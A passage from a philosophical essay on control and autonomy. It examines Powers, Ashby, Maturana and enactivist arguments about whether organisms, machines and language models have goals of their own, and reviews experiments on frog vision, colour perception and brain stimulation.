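p = o + d

Solving them for p gives:

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

If G is 100, raising the reference by 10 units raises the sensor signal by 9.9, but raising the disturbance by 10 units raises the signal by only 0.1. Control in this sense is a measurable asymmetry between the effects of the reference and the disturbance on the signal. Doubling G roughly halves the disturbance's remaining effect, and Powers noted that it leaves the amount of action almost unchanged.

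His theory also agrees with Maturana's on several points. Powers insisted that a control system contains no "controller", because control arises from the whole loop acting on its surroundings. He also held that the system ultimately controls its own sensor signal, not the outside world. If someone holds a lit match under a thermostat, the heater stays off however cold the room gets, much as the pilot with the stuck altimeter flies into the hill. Powers also wrote that the currents and voltages in an electronic circuit were just currents and voltages until an engineer named them. Engineers do supply the names, but the control doesn't depend on them. If someone swaps the comparator's two input wires, the motor will drive the pressure away from 327 pounds, whatever the signals are called.

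Powers extended the theory to organisms, but with thinner evidence. He described 600 to 800 small control systems in the human body, each of which compares the strain in a tendon with a reference signal from higher centres. The comparison takes place in the spinal cord. Higher control systems act by setting the references of lower ones, which leaves open where the references ultimately come from. Powers proposed that some, such as those for blood sugar and body temperature, are inborn, and he attributed them to DNA "for lack of a better idea". He presented the hierarchy as feasible, not as established anatomy. The equations therefore show what it would take for an organism to contain a control system, but only examining its internal workings can show whether it does, as biologists have done with the regulatory subsystems of bacteria.

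### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit on what any regulator can do. Suppose that six different disturbances can strike a system and that, under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. A regulator with only one response leaves all six outcomes possible. With two responses it cannot reduce them below three, and it needs six to guarantee a single outcome. In general:

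number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

This is a problem for the view that regulation exists only in descriptions, because describing a regulator differently does not give it more responses. Ashby conceded that the number of states an observer counts can depend on how well the observer can tell them apart. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are desirable. But once the states are fixed, the limit holds whichever outcome anyone prefers.

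Bich and Arnellos object that Ashby's approach fits living things badly because it assumes fixed goals and a system that rests until something disturbs it, with a special subsystem to block the disturbance. A cell is never at rest, since it continually replaces its own components, and it can respond to a disturbance through changes across its whole network, without a central controller. This is a reasonable objection to looking for a regulator behind every stable feature of a cell, but it does not show that cells have no regulators. The inequality also applies when many parts share the response, as long as one counts all their combinations.

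They add that autopoietic theory does not use the terms "regulation" and "control" because it connects them with teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. The account of the thermostat's switching includes no purpose, which suggests that the connection is weaker than the theory implies.

The cyberneticians also disagreed about how regulators work. According to Bich and Arnellos, Ashby regarded control by error, as in a thermostat, as imperfect because the controlled variable has to drift before the regulator responds. He thought a better regulator would detect the cause of a disturbance and block its effect in advance. Powers considered this a basic misunderstanding, because outside the laboratory a system faces too many causes to measure. Heating engineers use both methods. An outdoor sensor can turn up the boiler before a cold night chills the house, but it cannot detect an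 open window.

### Rivers, stars and organisms

Villalobos offers the most thorough recent defence of Maturana's conclusion. His position, which he calls strict naturalism, treats living things as complex but metaphysically ordinary natural systems. He argues that scientists explain rivers and stars without crediting them with purposes, meanings, agency or norms, and should explain organisms the same way. He regards "governor", "controller" and "command" as metaphors from human society that are harmless in engineering but lead people in biology to project human relations onto cells and brains.

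Villalobos explains the apparent purposefulness of organisms by their stability. Systems that return to certain states after a disturbance appear to be aiming at them. This appearance is like a mirage, which is a real effect with a physical explanation but cannot explain how nearby plants survive, since they cannot drink from it. Villalobos argues that an apparent purpose likewise needs explaining and cannot itself explain behaviour.

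Ashby also refused to use teleological explanations, and Villalobos quotes him in support. But Ashby continued to write about regulators, so rejecting purpose as an explanation does not require rejecting control. Villalobos admits that, for the sake of exposition, he makes Ashby and Maturana appear to agree entirely, and Bich and Arnellos consider Ashby's and Maturana's frameworks incompatible.

Villalobos also argues that a fully deterministic machine cannot control or regulate its behaviour, any more than a volcano can control its eruptions, because it never has an alternative way to act. By this reasoning, thermostats control nothing either. But Villalobos confuses two meanings of "alternative". A thermostat could not have acted differently in exactly the same conditions, but it would have kept the heater on for longer in colder weather, and control requires only this second kind of alternative.

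The comparison with rivers has a similar weakness. Powers mentions a cyberneticist, later a president of the American Society for Cybernetics, who thought a drop of water sliding down a slope was an adequate model of purposive behaviour. If someone tilts the slope, the drop ends up somewhere else, because nothing in it varies to compensate. A river is stable in some respects, such as returning to its bed after a flood. But it has no part like the float valve in a cistern, whose float drops with the water level and lets in more water. Anyone can disconnect the float and see that the valve no longer corrects the level. Stability is too broad a category to replace control, because it covers both the river and the cistern.

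Strict naturalism also makes the meaning of "control" depend too much on where a mechanism came from. Villalobos finds the word harmless for a thermostat, which people designed, but misleading for an organism. Yet if a cell contained the same arrangement of sensor, comparison and response, it would hold a variable steady in the same way, and removing the sensor would have the same effect. Origins matter more for goals, because a thermostat is set to 20 degrees only when somebody wants the room at that temperature, whereas nobody set the human body to 37. Villalobos takes this as a reason to say that the body has no goal, while enactivists take it as a reason to look for goals that belong to the organism itself.

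## Whether organisms have goals that machines lack

Most enactivists believe that an organism's goals, unlike a thermostat's setting, come from the organism itself. They kept Maturana's idea that a living thing determines its own changes, but dropped the claim that living things have no purposes. To defend this position, they need a property that thermostats and cash machines lack and that gives a system its own goals independently of any observer. They have proposed several, and critics have found most of them in machines, chemical reactions or candle flames.

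### How Varela came to accept purposes

In 1972 Varela agreed with Maturana that living things are purposeless. Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) shifted attention from self-production to autonomy. An autonomous system is an operationally closed network that forms a unit and determines which interactions it can have with its surroundings. He applied the idea to the nervous and immune systems as well as to cells.

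The book also relaxed the ban on talk of purpose by treating two kinds of explanation as complementary. An operational explanation follows causes step by step. A symbolic explanation skips the steps and relates events by their role in a wider setting. For example, a biologist who says that a gene codes for an enzyme is abbreviating a long series of chemical reactions. Varela accepted such abbreviations as useful but still held that purposes belonged to the description.

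Varela (1997) described an organism as a process that constitutes an identity, and added that he used "identity" without psychological connotations. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela 2002), published after Varela's death, went much further and called organisms subjects with purposes and values of their own.

They started from Immanuel Kant's distinction between two kinds of purpose. A river is useful to sailors, but Kant rejected the idea that it exists for their sake. In a tree, the leaves feed the roots and the roots supply the leaves, so each part exists by means of the others. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose and described it as "both cause and effect of itself". He held that people cannot help thinking of organisms this way, but he did not claim to know that organisms really have purposes.

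Weber and Varela thought later work allowed them to make that claim. The theory of autopoiesis explained how a thing could produce itself by ordinary chemistry, and the philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) explained why this should matter to the organism. A stone remains the same stone by keeping its matter, whereas a living body survives only by replacing its matter. It depends on supplies it may fail to get, and Jonas took this need to be the root of an organism's concern for its own existence. He thought people can recognise such concern in other creatures because they know it from their own lives. Weber and Varela extended this even to a bacterium swimming away from a harmful chemical.

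Self-production shows that a cell has needs in the conditional sense that it must take in food to continue. But a fire needs oxygen in the same sense. The further claim that continuing matters to the cell depends on the comparison with human experience, and that comparison is much less convincing for a bacterium than for a dog.

### Di Paolo and adaptivity

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading enactivist, identified a gap in the argument in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005): self-production is all or nothing. Suppose that a bacterium dies when the sugar around it falls below 2 units. A bacterium at 10 units and another at 3 satisfy the definition of self-production equally well, and the second still satisfies it if its sugar level falls to 2.5. Self-production alone therefore makes nothing better or worse for a cell as long as the cell survives. It also doesn't require the cell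 to respond to a shortage, since a cell with large reserves might survive the shortage without responding.

Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, a system's ability to regulate its states and its relation to its surroundings according to the limits of what it can survive. As an adaptive system approaches those limits, it distinguishes changes that take it closer from changes that take it further away, and turns the first kind into the second. A bacterium that changes direction when it detects falling sugar is adaptive. A fall from 10 units to 5 can count as worse for it, even though it could survive at either level.

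This was an improvement because biologists can check whether a cell has a mechanism that responds to the trend, and what happens to the cell without it. According to García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, Di Paolo wanted to arrive at notions such as meaning using purely descriptive terms, without assuming purpose at the outset.

Adaptivity is a kind of regulation, which also brings enactivism close to the cybernetics of Ashby and Powers. A bacterium differs from a thermostat in the variable it regulates. A thermostat will last for years in a freezing house, but a bacterium that stops finding food will die. An enactivist can therefore say that a goal belongs to a system if the system regulates the conditions of its own survival, and that whether it does so does not depend on who is describing it.

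The criterion fits some goals badly. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, so the goal of their journey does not prolong their lives. Enactivists can reply that survival is only the most basic source of goals, and that habits and social practices also maintain themselves and give rise to their own standards. This is plausible for people, but it does not explain the salmon's goal.

### The cell and the cash machine

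Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) presented the fullest version of the enactivist view, with the motto "Where there is life there is mind". Thompson contrasted cells, animals, ant colonies and people, which determine themselves, with an automatic bank machine, which is "determined and controlled from the outside". He connected self-determination with operational closure. On this view, an autonomous system has no inputs or outputs in the usual sense, because outside events only perturb activity the system is already producing.

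Self-determination doesn't clearly separate organisms from machines. If it means that a system's structure fixes how it responds, the cash machine has it too, since its structure is why it doesn't dispense money when someone inserts a library card. If it means that no outside agent can determine what the system does next, cells often lack it. For example, a virus can inject its DNA into a bacterium and make it produce more viruses.

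A bank decided what the cash machine was for, but nobody decided what the cell was for. A system without a designer may have goals of its own, but the lack of a designer does not show that it does. Nobody decided what rivers are for either, and few people conclude that rivers have purposes of their own.

Thompson also argued that organisms give their surroundings a significance that those surroundings would otherwise lack. For example, sucrose is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium can metabolise it. This is correct, but petrol is likewise fuel only in relation to an engine. Enactivists have to explain why a bacterium's relation to sucrose gives the bacterium a point of view when an engine's relation to petrol does not give the engine one.

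### The circle and the arrow

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argued that Thompson could not get purposes out of closure. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What an organism senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses.
2. This loop has no first or last step. An observer can start with the stimulus or with the movement.
3. The surroundings are one more link in the loop, since movements affect the senses by way of the surroundings.
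4. Nothing about the loop as such marks out the surroundings as the part at which the rest is directed.
5. Closure therefore cannot explain how an organism comes to be directed at its surroundings.

Some argue that a loop, unlike an arrow, does not point anywhere. Maturana had drawn the opposite conclusion to Thompson from the same loop. He held that a living system has no inside or outside in its closed operation.

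Enactivists could answer that organisms are also selective, because they respond to some features of their surroundings and ignore others. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame depends on oxygen and is indifferent to argon, but nobody thinks it values oxygen. They allow that closure and selectivity might together produce purpose, but since neither does so alone, enactivists need to explain why the combination would.

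The argument against closure succeeds, but Villalobos and Ward go too far in saying that every part of the loop has the same role. With a thermostat, a change in the weather hardly alters the room temperature, but turning the dial does. An investigator can therefore find out what the loop is holding steady by disturbing each part in turn. The loop has a modest kind of direction, which comes from how its parts respond and not from its being a loop.

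Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but decline to discuss it, and their flame lacks it. A flame shrinks as the wax runs out, but it does nothing to get more wax. So the flame is a better objection to Thompson's argument from closure and selectivity than to Di Paolo's.

A year later, in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016), they criticised enactivism's debt to Jonas, arguing that he projected human experience onto other organisms and that this anthropomorphism conflicts with enactivists' hope of giving cognitive science a new framework. This objection is stronger against enactivism's claims about concern than against its claims about regulation, because an investigator can test whether a bacterium steers away from a poison without deciding whether the poison matters to it.

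### Who benefits?

García-Valdecasas believes that organisms have purposes but denies that self-production explains them. In an autocatalytic set of three kinds of molecule, A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set keeps reproducing itself, but nothing benefits, because the new molecules of A are different molecules from the old ones and "the set" is only an abstraction.

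Maturana and Varela had excluded such reactions because a container, not the reactions, determines where they take place. García-Valdecasas replies that Varela defined life by its organisation, not its materials, so a physical boundary should not matter. This reply is weak because making a boundary is a process, which a definition can require without specifying what the boundary is made of. But it still isn't obvious why enclosing the three reactions in a membrane would create something that benefits from them.

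In a different account that also grew out of the theory of autopoiesis, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio hold that a part has a function if its effects help maintain the system that maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart in repair. García-Valdecasas objects that this identifies only a necessary condition, and that hearts are also necessary for heart attacks. But Moreno and Mossio can exclude heart attacks, which don't help maintain the body. The better objection is that they show how an organism contributes to its own survival, but not that survival is good for it.

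García-Valdecasas prefers the theory of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, which starts from the fact that many self-organising processes use up what drives them. The whirlpool in a draining bath, for example, helps to empty the bath. Deacon suggested that life began when two such processes limited each other, and imagined a simple case called an autogen. In it, an autocatalytic set produces by-product molecules that assemble into a shell like that of a virus. The shell encloses the set and stops the reactions before they exhaust their materials. If the shell later breaks open where fresh materials are available, the reactions start again and produce a new shell.

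The autogen proposal has an advantage over talk of concern because chemists could try to make an autogen. García-Valdecasas considers the whole autogen the beneficiary because its parts work in a way that preserves it. But anyone who denies that oxygen is good for a flame can equally deny that a new shell is good for an autogen. Knowing every reaction in an autogen would not settle whether "good for the system" means anything more than "helps the system to continue". If it means only that, organisms have goods of their own, and machines could have them too.

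### One thermostat, two houses

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) asked in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* whether a computing machine could meet the enactivists' own tests for autonomy. They began with a thermostat whose sensor is in one house and heater in another. The sensor affects the heater, but the heater never affects the sensor. If both are in the same house, the heater warms the air and the air affects the sensor, which closes the circuit.

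The difference can be large. If the sensor from the heater and room described earlier is moved to an unheated house on a day when it is 0 °C outdoors, it reads about 0 °C and the heater never switches off. The heated house then warms towards 40 °C, where it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. Moving the sensor back into the heated house brings the temperature there down to about 20 °C, without any change to the sensor, the heater or the wiring between them.

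Villalobos and Dewhurst conclude that the closed circuit has no inputs or outputs of its own. A householder treats the room temperature as the input because that is what they care about. One could equally say that the heater receives an input from the sensor, or the sensor from the air. Although the choice of starting point is arbitrary, the closure is not, because whatever anyone calls the thermostat's parts, it regulates something only when they are all in the same house.

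This kind of closure is also very common. A cash machine and its customer form a closed circuit, because what the screen shows and which keys the customer presses depend on each other. Enactivists usually mean something stricter, in which processes depend on one another to exist. The thermostat does not meet this standard, because it does not produce the air in the room and would still exist without it.

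### A Turing machine that closes on itself

Villalobos and Dewhurst base their main argument on the Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Its head reads one symbol at a time from a tape and follows fixed rules to write a symbol, move along the tape or change its internal state. Turing modelled the machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The psychologist Andrew Wells pointed out in 1998 that the tape corresponds to the paper and therefore belongs to the machine's surroundings. Enactivists can hardly object to this, because Thompson also emphasises that the first computers were people who used their hands, eyes and paper.

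A machine that adds one to a binary number illustrates the argument. Its head starts at the right-hand end of the tape. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one place left. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 0111 (seven), it changes the three 1s to 0s and then the 0 to a 1, leaving 1000 (eight). At each step, what the head reads depends on where it has moved, which depends on what it read before. Villalobos and Dewhurst conclude that the machine is closed in the way that enactivists say the nervous system is. An open version would read from one tape and write and move only on another.

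They then tested for self-determination, which they identify with Maturana's structural determinism. A machine with a light-sensitive reader responds only to marks that are dark and large enough, so its structure determines what can affect it. Its structure also determines how it responds, since another machine might respond to the same 0 by leaving it unchanged and moving the other way. A Turing machine therefore passes this test as well.

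Maturana held that every physical thing is structure-determined, so it is no surprise that the machine is too. Enactivists therefore cannot use structural determinism to separate organisms from machines. The tape may still give the machine instructions, since if someone writes 0011 on it instead of 0111, the same machine produces 0100 instead of 1000.

They argued only that being a computer does not by itself prevent a system from being autonomous, not that Turing machines have minds or that brains are computers. They had already addressed a related objection in *Why post-cognitivism does not (necessarily) entail anti-computationalism* (2017), where they argued that a process can be a computation without representing anything.

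### Precariousness

Enactivists such as Di Paolo and Thompson (2014) also require a genuinely autonomous system to be precarious, meaning that its processes stop or run down without the support they give one another. They distinguish influences that only modify a process from conditions that make it possible. Turning down a thermostat's dial changes how it regulates the room, while unplugging it stops the regulation. But its electricity comes from a power station whether or not the thermostat regulates the room, so the thermostat is not precarious in their sense.

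Villalobos and Dewhurst saw no reason in principle why a computer could not depend on its own activity to keep running. They imagined a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and uses its computations to find more of it, so that the computations and the energy supply would depend on each other. They admitted that this did not settle whether such a machine would have purposes or standards of its own.

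A robotic lawnmower that returns to its charging station when its battery runs low comes fairly close to having a goal in the way an organism does. If its program stopped steering it back, the battery would run down and the program would stop. But the mower does not replace its blades, motor or circuits, whereas a cell continually renews most of its parts. A mower with a flat battery can also sit in a shed for months and still work once recharged, while a cell without energy soon decays. This last difference has exceptions, since clinics freeze embryos and thaw them years later.

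Precariousness is also not enough to give a system goals. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the burning vapour produces the heat that melts more wax. The flame is closed and precarious, but it does nothing to avoid going out. The proposed tests therefore pick out different systems:

| System | Processes form a loop | Loop sustains itself | Responds to threats to its own operation | Renews most of its parts |
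|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and heater in one house | Yes | No | No | No |
| Turing machine that adds one | Yes | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robotic lawnmower | Yes | Partly | Yes, to a low battery | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium passes all four tests, so enactivists can distinguish existing organisms from existing machines without mentioning experience. But the distinction depends on how machines are currently built, and it is a matter of degree. It also doesn't settle whether passing the tests amounts to having a purpose.

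Casper and Artese (2020), in *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate*, object that Villalobos and Dewhurst tested machines against Maturana's theory but attributed the result to enactivism. Current enactivists require adaptivity as well as closure, and a Turing machine with its tape is not adaptive. This is a good objection to the ordinary Turing machine but not to the imagined one that looks for energy. Casper and Artese also object that the tape is a strongly deterministic environment, but this matters less because a deterministic system can still regulate itself.

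Casper and Artese's other main objection is that the same computation can run on many different materials, whereas enactivists hold that a particular living body shapes the mind in ways that nothing else could replace. If enactivists are right, a full description of an organism's computations would leave out part of its mind. Casper and Artese do not rule out combining enactivism with computation, but they think it would be much harder than Villalobos and Dewhurst suggest.

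### What enactivists say about language models

A language model passes the two tests that the Turing machine passed. It generates text in small pieces, adding each piece to the text from which it generates the next, so the text acts as the tape. Its structure also determines how it responds to a prompt. Enactivists therefore argue about the remaining conditions.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied three conditions for autonomous agency and concluded that ChatGPT and similar systems are not autonomous agents. An agent must be an individual produced by its own activity, but a language model is not produced by its conversations. An agent must also generate its own norms or goals, which they found that language models do not do. Finally, an agent must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings, a condition they judged language models to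 fail only in part. This last judgement depends heavily on the set-up, since a program that works for hours on a single request starts many interactions that no user asked for individually.

They called a language model an interlocutor and "a library-that-talks" rather than just another tool, and held that people can have genuine experiences of conversation with it. They also argued that it can affect both what people intend to say and how they say it. For example, a person who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence may not have had that thought before reading it.

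Barandiaran and Almendros accept the language model as an unusual kind of conversation partner, but Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann deny in *Large Models of What?* (2024) that it takes part in language as people do. They treat language as something people do together, not as a body of text that a model could capture completely. They argue that language requires embodiment, participation and precariousness, all of which language models lack.

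Birhane and McGann also think that precariousness is probably incompatible with the present design of language models, whereas Villalobos and Dewhurst see no obstacle in principle to building a precarious computer. A language model can already help to keep itself running, in the sense that its answers attract customers whose payments cover the electricity. But its stored parameters do not decay when the payments stop, and it can earn this money without detecting a shortfall or acting to correct it. A program that monitored its own funds and looked for work when they ran low would come closer to meeting Di Paolo's condition. Enactivists who think that goals depend on regulation would then have to take its goals seriously, while those who follow Jonas could still ask whether running out of money mattered to it.

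## Experiments on perception

Maturana thought that experiments on vision supported his claim that the nervous system is a closed network without inputs or outputs. In the introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, he traced this idea to a study of colour vision that he and two colleagues published in 1968. He added that experiments on rotated eyes in the early 1940s could have led others to the same conclusion, though he didn't know whether they had. He meant Leon Stone's work on salamanders, but Roger Sperry's similar experiments on newts and frogs are better known.

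### Rotated eyes

Sperry, an American neurobiologist, wanted to know how nerve fibres find the right connections. Amphibians can regrow a severed optic nerve, so he could disconnect and rotate an eye, then see how the animal behaved once its sight returned. The National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) says he was testing whether it would see normally or permanently upside down and reversed. In the newt surgery described in Discover's *The Brain Is Made of Its Own Architects*, Sperry eased out each eye with a jeweller's forceps, rotated it 180 degrees and pressed it back into its socket. Two days later he cut the optic nerve through the roof of the mouth.

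Sperry wrote in *The Eye and the Brain*, his summary in Scientific American, that the newt saw upside down after its nerve grew back. He inferred this from how the animals moved. The science blog Synthetic Daisies (2020) describes a film of a frog that catches flies easily before the operation and afterwards flicks its tongue in exactly the opposite direction. Sperry's animals never learned to correct the error.

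The regrown fibres had returned to their old destinations in the brain, but those connections now misdirected the animal. Light from a fly overhead normally falls on the lower part of a frog's retina, and activity there leads to an upward strike. After the rotation, the same light falls on what used to be the upper part, so the frog strikes downwards. Maturana and Varela (2001) describe a simpler version in *О лягушках и детях-волках*, a Russian edition of a chapter from their popular book *The Tree of Knowledge*. The surgeon rotates a tadpole's eye without damaging the optic nerve and waits for the tadpole to become a frog. They conclude that "up" and "down" are part of the observer's description, and that the frog has only a link between places on its retina and movements of its tongue.

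The result strongly supports the claim that every outside influence works through the system's structure, since the same fly in the same place now has the opposite effect. It does not support the claim that the outside specifies nothing about the result. If one measures directions as angles around the eye's line of sight, the frog's behaviour is roughly:

before the operation: strike = position of fly

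after the operation: strike = position of fly + 180°

The fly's position determines the direction of the strike as precisely as it did before the operation. An experimenter could make the operated frog strike in almost any direction by holding a fly on a wire on the opposite side. If the frog's wiring had already fixed the direction and the fly had only triggered the strike, the frog would have struck the same way wherever the fly was.

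The experiment also bears on structural coupling. The frog's aim did not recover even after it had missed hundreds of flies, so an ordinary frog's accuracy probably comes more from evolution and growth than from practice. People are more adaptable. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, and after several days he could move around fairly well.

### The frog's optic nerve

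In 1959 Maturana, Jerome Lettvin, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published recordings from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. Physiologists had usually tested such fibres with spots of light. The four researchers moved objects about in front of the frog and found that most fibres belonged to one of four kinds:

| Kind of fibre | What makes it fire |
|---|---|
| Contrast detector | A sharp edge in a small area, whether moving or still |
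| Convexity detector | A dark object with a curved edge moving against the background |
| Moving-edge detector | An edge moving anywhere in a larger area |
| Dimming detector | Darkening over the largest area |

The first two kinds were about thirty times as common as the last two. A convexity detector fired most when a small dark object entered its area, stopped and then moved about intermittently. It continued to fire after the object stopped, unless a shadow passed over it. Neither moving a picture of grass and flowers nor changing the general lighting affected it. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

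These findings show how much an animal's structure determines what counts as a stimulus. A convexity detector does not respond to a change in brightness that a light meter would register. But a fibre that fires for a small moving object and not for a moving background, such as a meadow, still carries information about what is in front of the frog. The information is crude, since the fibre would respond as well to a pellet on a wire as to a fly, but it is enough to help the frog feed.

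The frog's brain also preserves information about place. Each of the four kinds of fibre ends in its own layer of the tectum, the frog's main visual centre, and each layer forms a continuous map of the retina. The researchers repeated Sperry's regeneration experiment without turning the eye. They cut one optic nerve in a few frogs, and after about three months all four maps had re-formed in the right order. The new maps were blurred at first; in one frog, after 90 days, each point in the tectum received signals from an area about 30 degrees across instead of the usual 15.

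Maturana later said that he and Lettvin had assumed that frogs obtain information about an independent world and use it to compute what to do. The recordings did not contradict that assumption. In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) described vision differently. He wrote that light changes a cat's receptors, but a bird changes the cat, through the relations between the activated receptors. This also describes well how a convexity detector works. But those relations depend on where the bird is and how it moves, so the description gives no reason to stop speaking of information.

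### Colours and wavelengths

Maturana changed his mind while studying colour. He and Samy Frenk began recording from pigeons in 1961, and their work on the perception of shapes went smoothly. In 1964 Gabriela Uribe joined them and they turned to colour vision. Like other researchers, they found that some retinal ganglion cells, the cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve, are excited by light from one part of the spectrum and inhibited by light from another. But they could not explain the colours people see by matching these cells' activity to the light arriving from the world.

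Very different lights can look the same. A yellow patch on a computer screen gives off a mixture of red and green light and almost none of the wavelengths that look yellow on their own. The same light can also look different depending on its surroundings, as when a grey patch looks slightly green against a red background.

Maturana, Uribe and Frenk therefore compared retinal activity with the colour names people use rather than with wavelengths. This required them to describe the activity of ganglion cells without referring to the stimulus, and to treat a person's report of a colour as representing the state of the whole nervous system. They published the result in 1968 as *A Biological Theory of Relativistic Colour Coding in the Primate Retina*. Maturana later wrote that the approach had generated the observer's whole range of colours. He concluded that one has to "close off the nervous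 system" to explain how it works, and that perception specifies a reality rather than grasping one that already exists.

This conclusion goes much further than the evidence. A colour that does not match the wavelengths coming from one spot may still match something else outside the viewer. A lemon looks yellow both at noon and under a warm lamp, although it sends quite different light to the eye, because the visual system takes account of the surroundings. Its apparent colour follows a property of the lemon, the way its skin reflects light, more closely than it follows the light reaching the eye. Maturana himself observed that the geometry of a scene affects the cells' responses, as one would expect if the visual system were making this kind of correction.

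The link between the retina and colour names has also proved looser than the 1968 theory needed. The ganglion cells compare signals from different types of cones, the receptors for colour. The colours that most excite or inhibit these cells do not closely match what people call pure red, green, yellow and blue. Many vision scientists now consider it misleading to name the cells after colours.

### Is the nervous system closed?

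Maturana's argument for closure depends on the loop that runs from neurons through the muscles and the surroundings back to the sense organs, not on the details of colour vision. To defend it, he imagined an observer standing in a synaptic cleft, the gap between two neurons. This observer could call the surface on one side an output and the surface on the other an input, but would then be describing an open network and not a nervous system. He thought people make the same mistake when they treat the eyes as inputs and the muscles as outputs.

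Heinz von Foerster, whose laboratory in Illinois Maturana visited in 1968, held a similar view. Ceruti and Damiano (2018), in *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind*, summarise it as the idea that an organism is open to energy but closed to information, and creates information by giving its own meaning to disturbances. They contrast this with McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model, in which networks of simplified neurons turn inputs into outputs by the rules of logic.

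The comparison with the synaptic cleft overlooks that what happens in a cleft normally depends on the neuron that releases chemicals into it, whereas a fly may take off for reasons unrelated to the frog. If someone switches on a lamp in a dark room, the receptors in a frog's eye respond to a change that no earlier activity in the frog caused. An input in Ashby's sense is a variable that can change independently of the system, as the light does here. A drug that a doctor introduces into the cleft is also an input in this sense.

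Maturana's definition of closure allows such inputs. It requires every change in neural activity to lead to other changes in neural activity, but a change need not result from earlier neural activity. A network can therefore meet this definition even if its next state depends on the lamp.

The claim with the clearest experimental consequences is that a closed network "cannot discriminate between internally and externally triggered changes". Maturana inferred that a nervous system cannot distinguish perception from hallucination, and that only observers comparing their accounts can.

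Seeing and recalling have much in common. Tomoyasu Horikawa (2025) scanned the brains of six people while they watched more than 2,000 short silent videos, and trained a program to turn each person's brain activity into a written description of the video. The descriptions were good enough to pick out the right video from 100 candidates about half the time. The program also worked, less accurately, when people recalled a video, although Horikawa had trained it only on activity recorded during viewing.

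But nervous systems can often distinguish changes they have caused from changes that come from outside. Sperry found evidence of this in 1950, when fish with a rotated eye kept swimming in circles. He proposed that when a fish turns, its brain sends its visual centres a signal that normally cancels the resulting shift of the image. With the eye upside down, the image shifts the other way, so the signal adds to the apparent movement and the fish keeps turning. Similarly, the room seems to move when a person gently presses the side of one eye through the lid, but not when the eye muscles turn the eye.

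Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) studied how people distinguish seeing from imagining. Their 26 volunteers looked for a faint striped pattern in visual noise while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. When they vividly imagined the same pattern, they were more likely to report that it was there. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, predicted their judgement whether or not it was correct. Maturana was therefore right that a brain can judge only from its own activity, but that activity usually differs enough between seeing and imagining for people to tell them apart.

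### Producing percepts from outside

A defender of Maturana can reply to the decoding experiment that the information exists only for the scientist who reads the scan. This reply is harder to make about stimulation experiments, in which scientists change brain activity and the animal or person responds. Maturana and Poerksen (2011), in *From Being to Doing*, repeat the claim that outside agents only trigger changes. Neuroscientists can now test this claim on chosen groups of neurons.

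In 2019, two groups used holographic stimulation, which shapes laser light so that it falls on many selected neurons at once. The neurons contain a light-sensitive protein that makes them fire. James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues trained mice to lick a spout when they saw stripes in one direction and to hold back when they saw stripes at right angles to it. They recorded which neurons in each mouse's visual cortex responded to which stripes. With no stripes on the screen, stimulating about twenty neurons that responded to one direction was enough to make the mouse respond as if it had seen those stripes.

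Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues trained mice on a similar task and made them lick by stimulating just two well-chosen neurons, which activated the rest of their group. Stimulating neurons that did not favour either pattern made the mice perform worse, so the effect depended on which neurons fired and not just on how many.

People can describe what they see, while a mouse that licks or holds back reveals little about its experience. Michael Beauchamp, Daniel Yoshor and colleagues (2020) worked with sighted and blind volunteers who had electrodes on their visual cortex. Stimulating one electrode made the person see a spot of light at a particular place in their visual field. Stimulating several at once did not produce a recognisable letter. But when the researchers stimulated them one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm, the volunteers could recognise the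 letter the researchers had chosen.

An experiment on colour comes even closer to Maturana's research. James Fong, Ren Ng and colleagues (2025) mapped the individual cones in a small part of the retina in five people. They then aimed tiny doses of green laser light at selected cones while tracking the eye's movements. When they aimed only at the cones most sensitive to medium wavelengths, which no natural light stimulates alone, the volunteers saw an extraordinarily intense blue-green. The volunteers could match it with ordinary light only after adding white to it. When the researchers deliberately made the aim inaccurate, the volunteers saw the laser's usual green. By choosing other cones, the researchers could use the same laser to show a red line or a moving red dot.

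This is excellent evidence for Maturana's point that wavelength does not determine colour, because the wavelength never changed. It also shows that outsiders can decide what colour a person will see.

All these experiments depended on the structure of each subject's brain or eye. The researchers had to map each mouse's neurons, the spots of light each volunteer saw and each retina's cones, and the same pattern of stimulation would probably have had a different effect on another individual. An untrained mouse would have had no reason to lick. The experiments therefore support Maturana's claim that every outside influence works through the subject's own structure.

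It counts against his further claim that the outside specifies nothing about the result. Once the researchers had a map, they could get a different response from an unchanged brain just by stimulating different cells. A pianist has to know which key sounds which note, but the tune still depends on which keys the pianist presses. The control was far from complete, since the mice sometimes made mistakes and the stimulation spread to neurons the researchers had not chosen. Better maps should reduce such errors, so knowing more about a system's structure can give an outsider more power to specify what happens in it.

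## Experiments on embryos and antibodies

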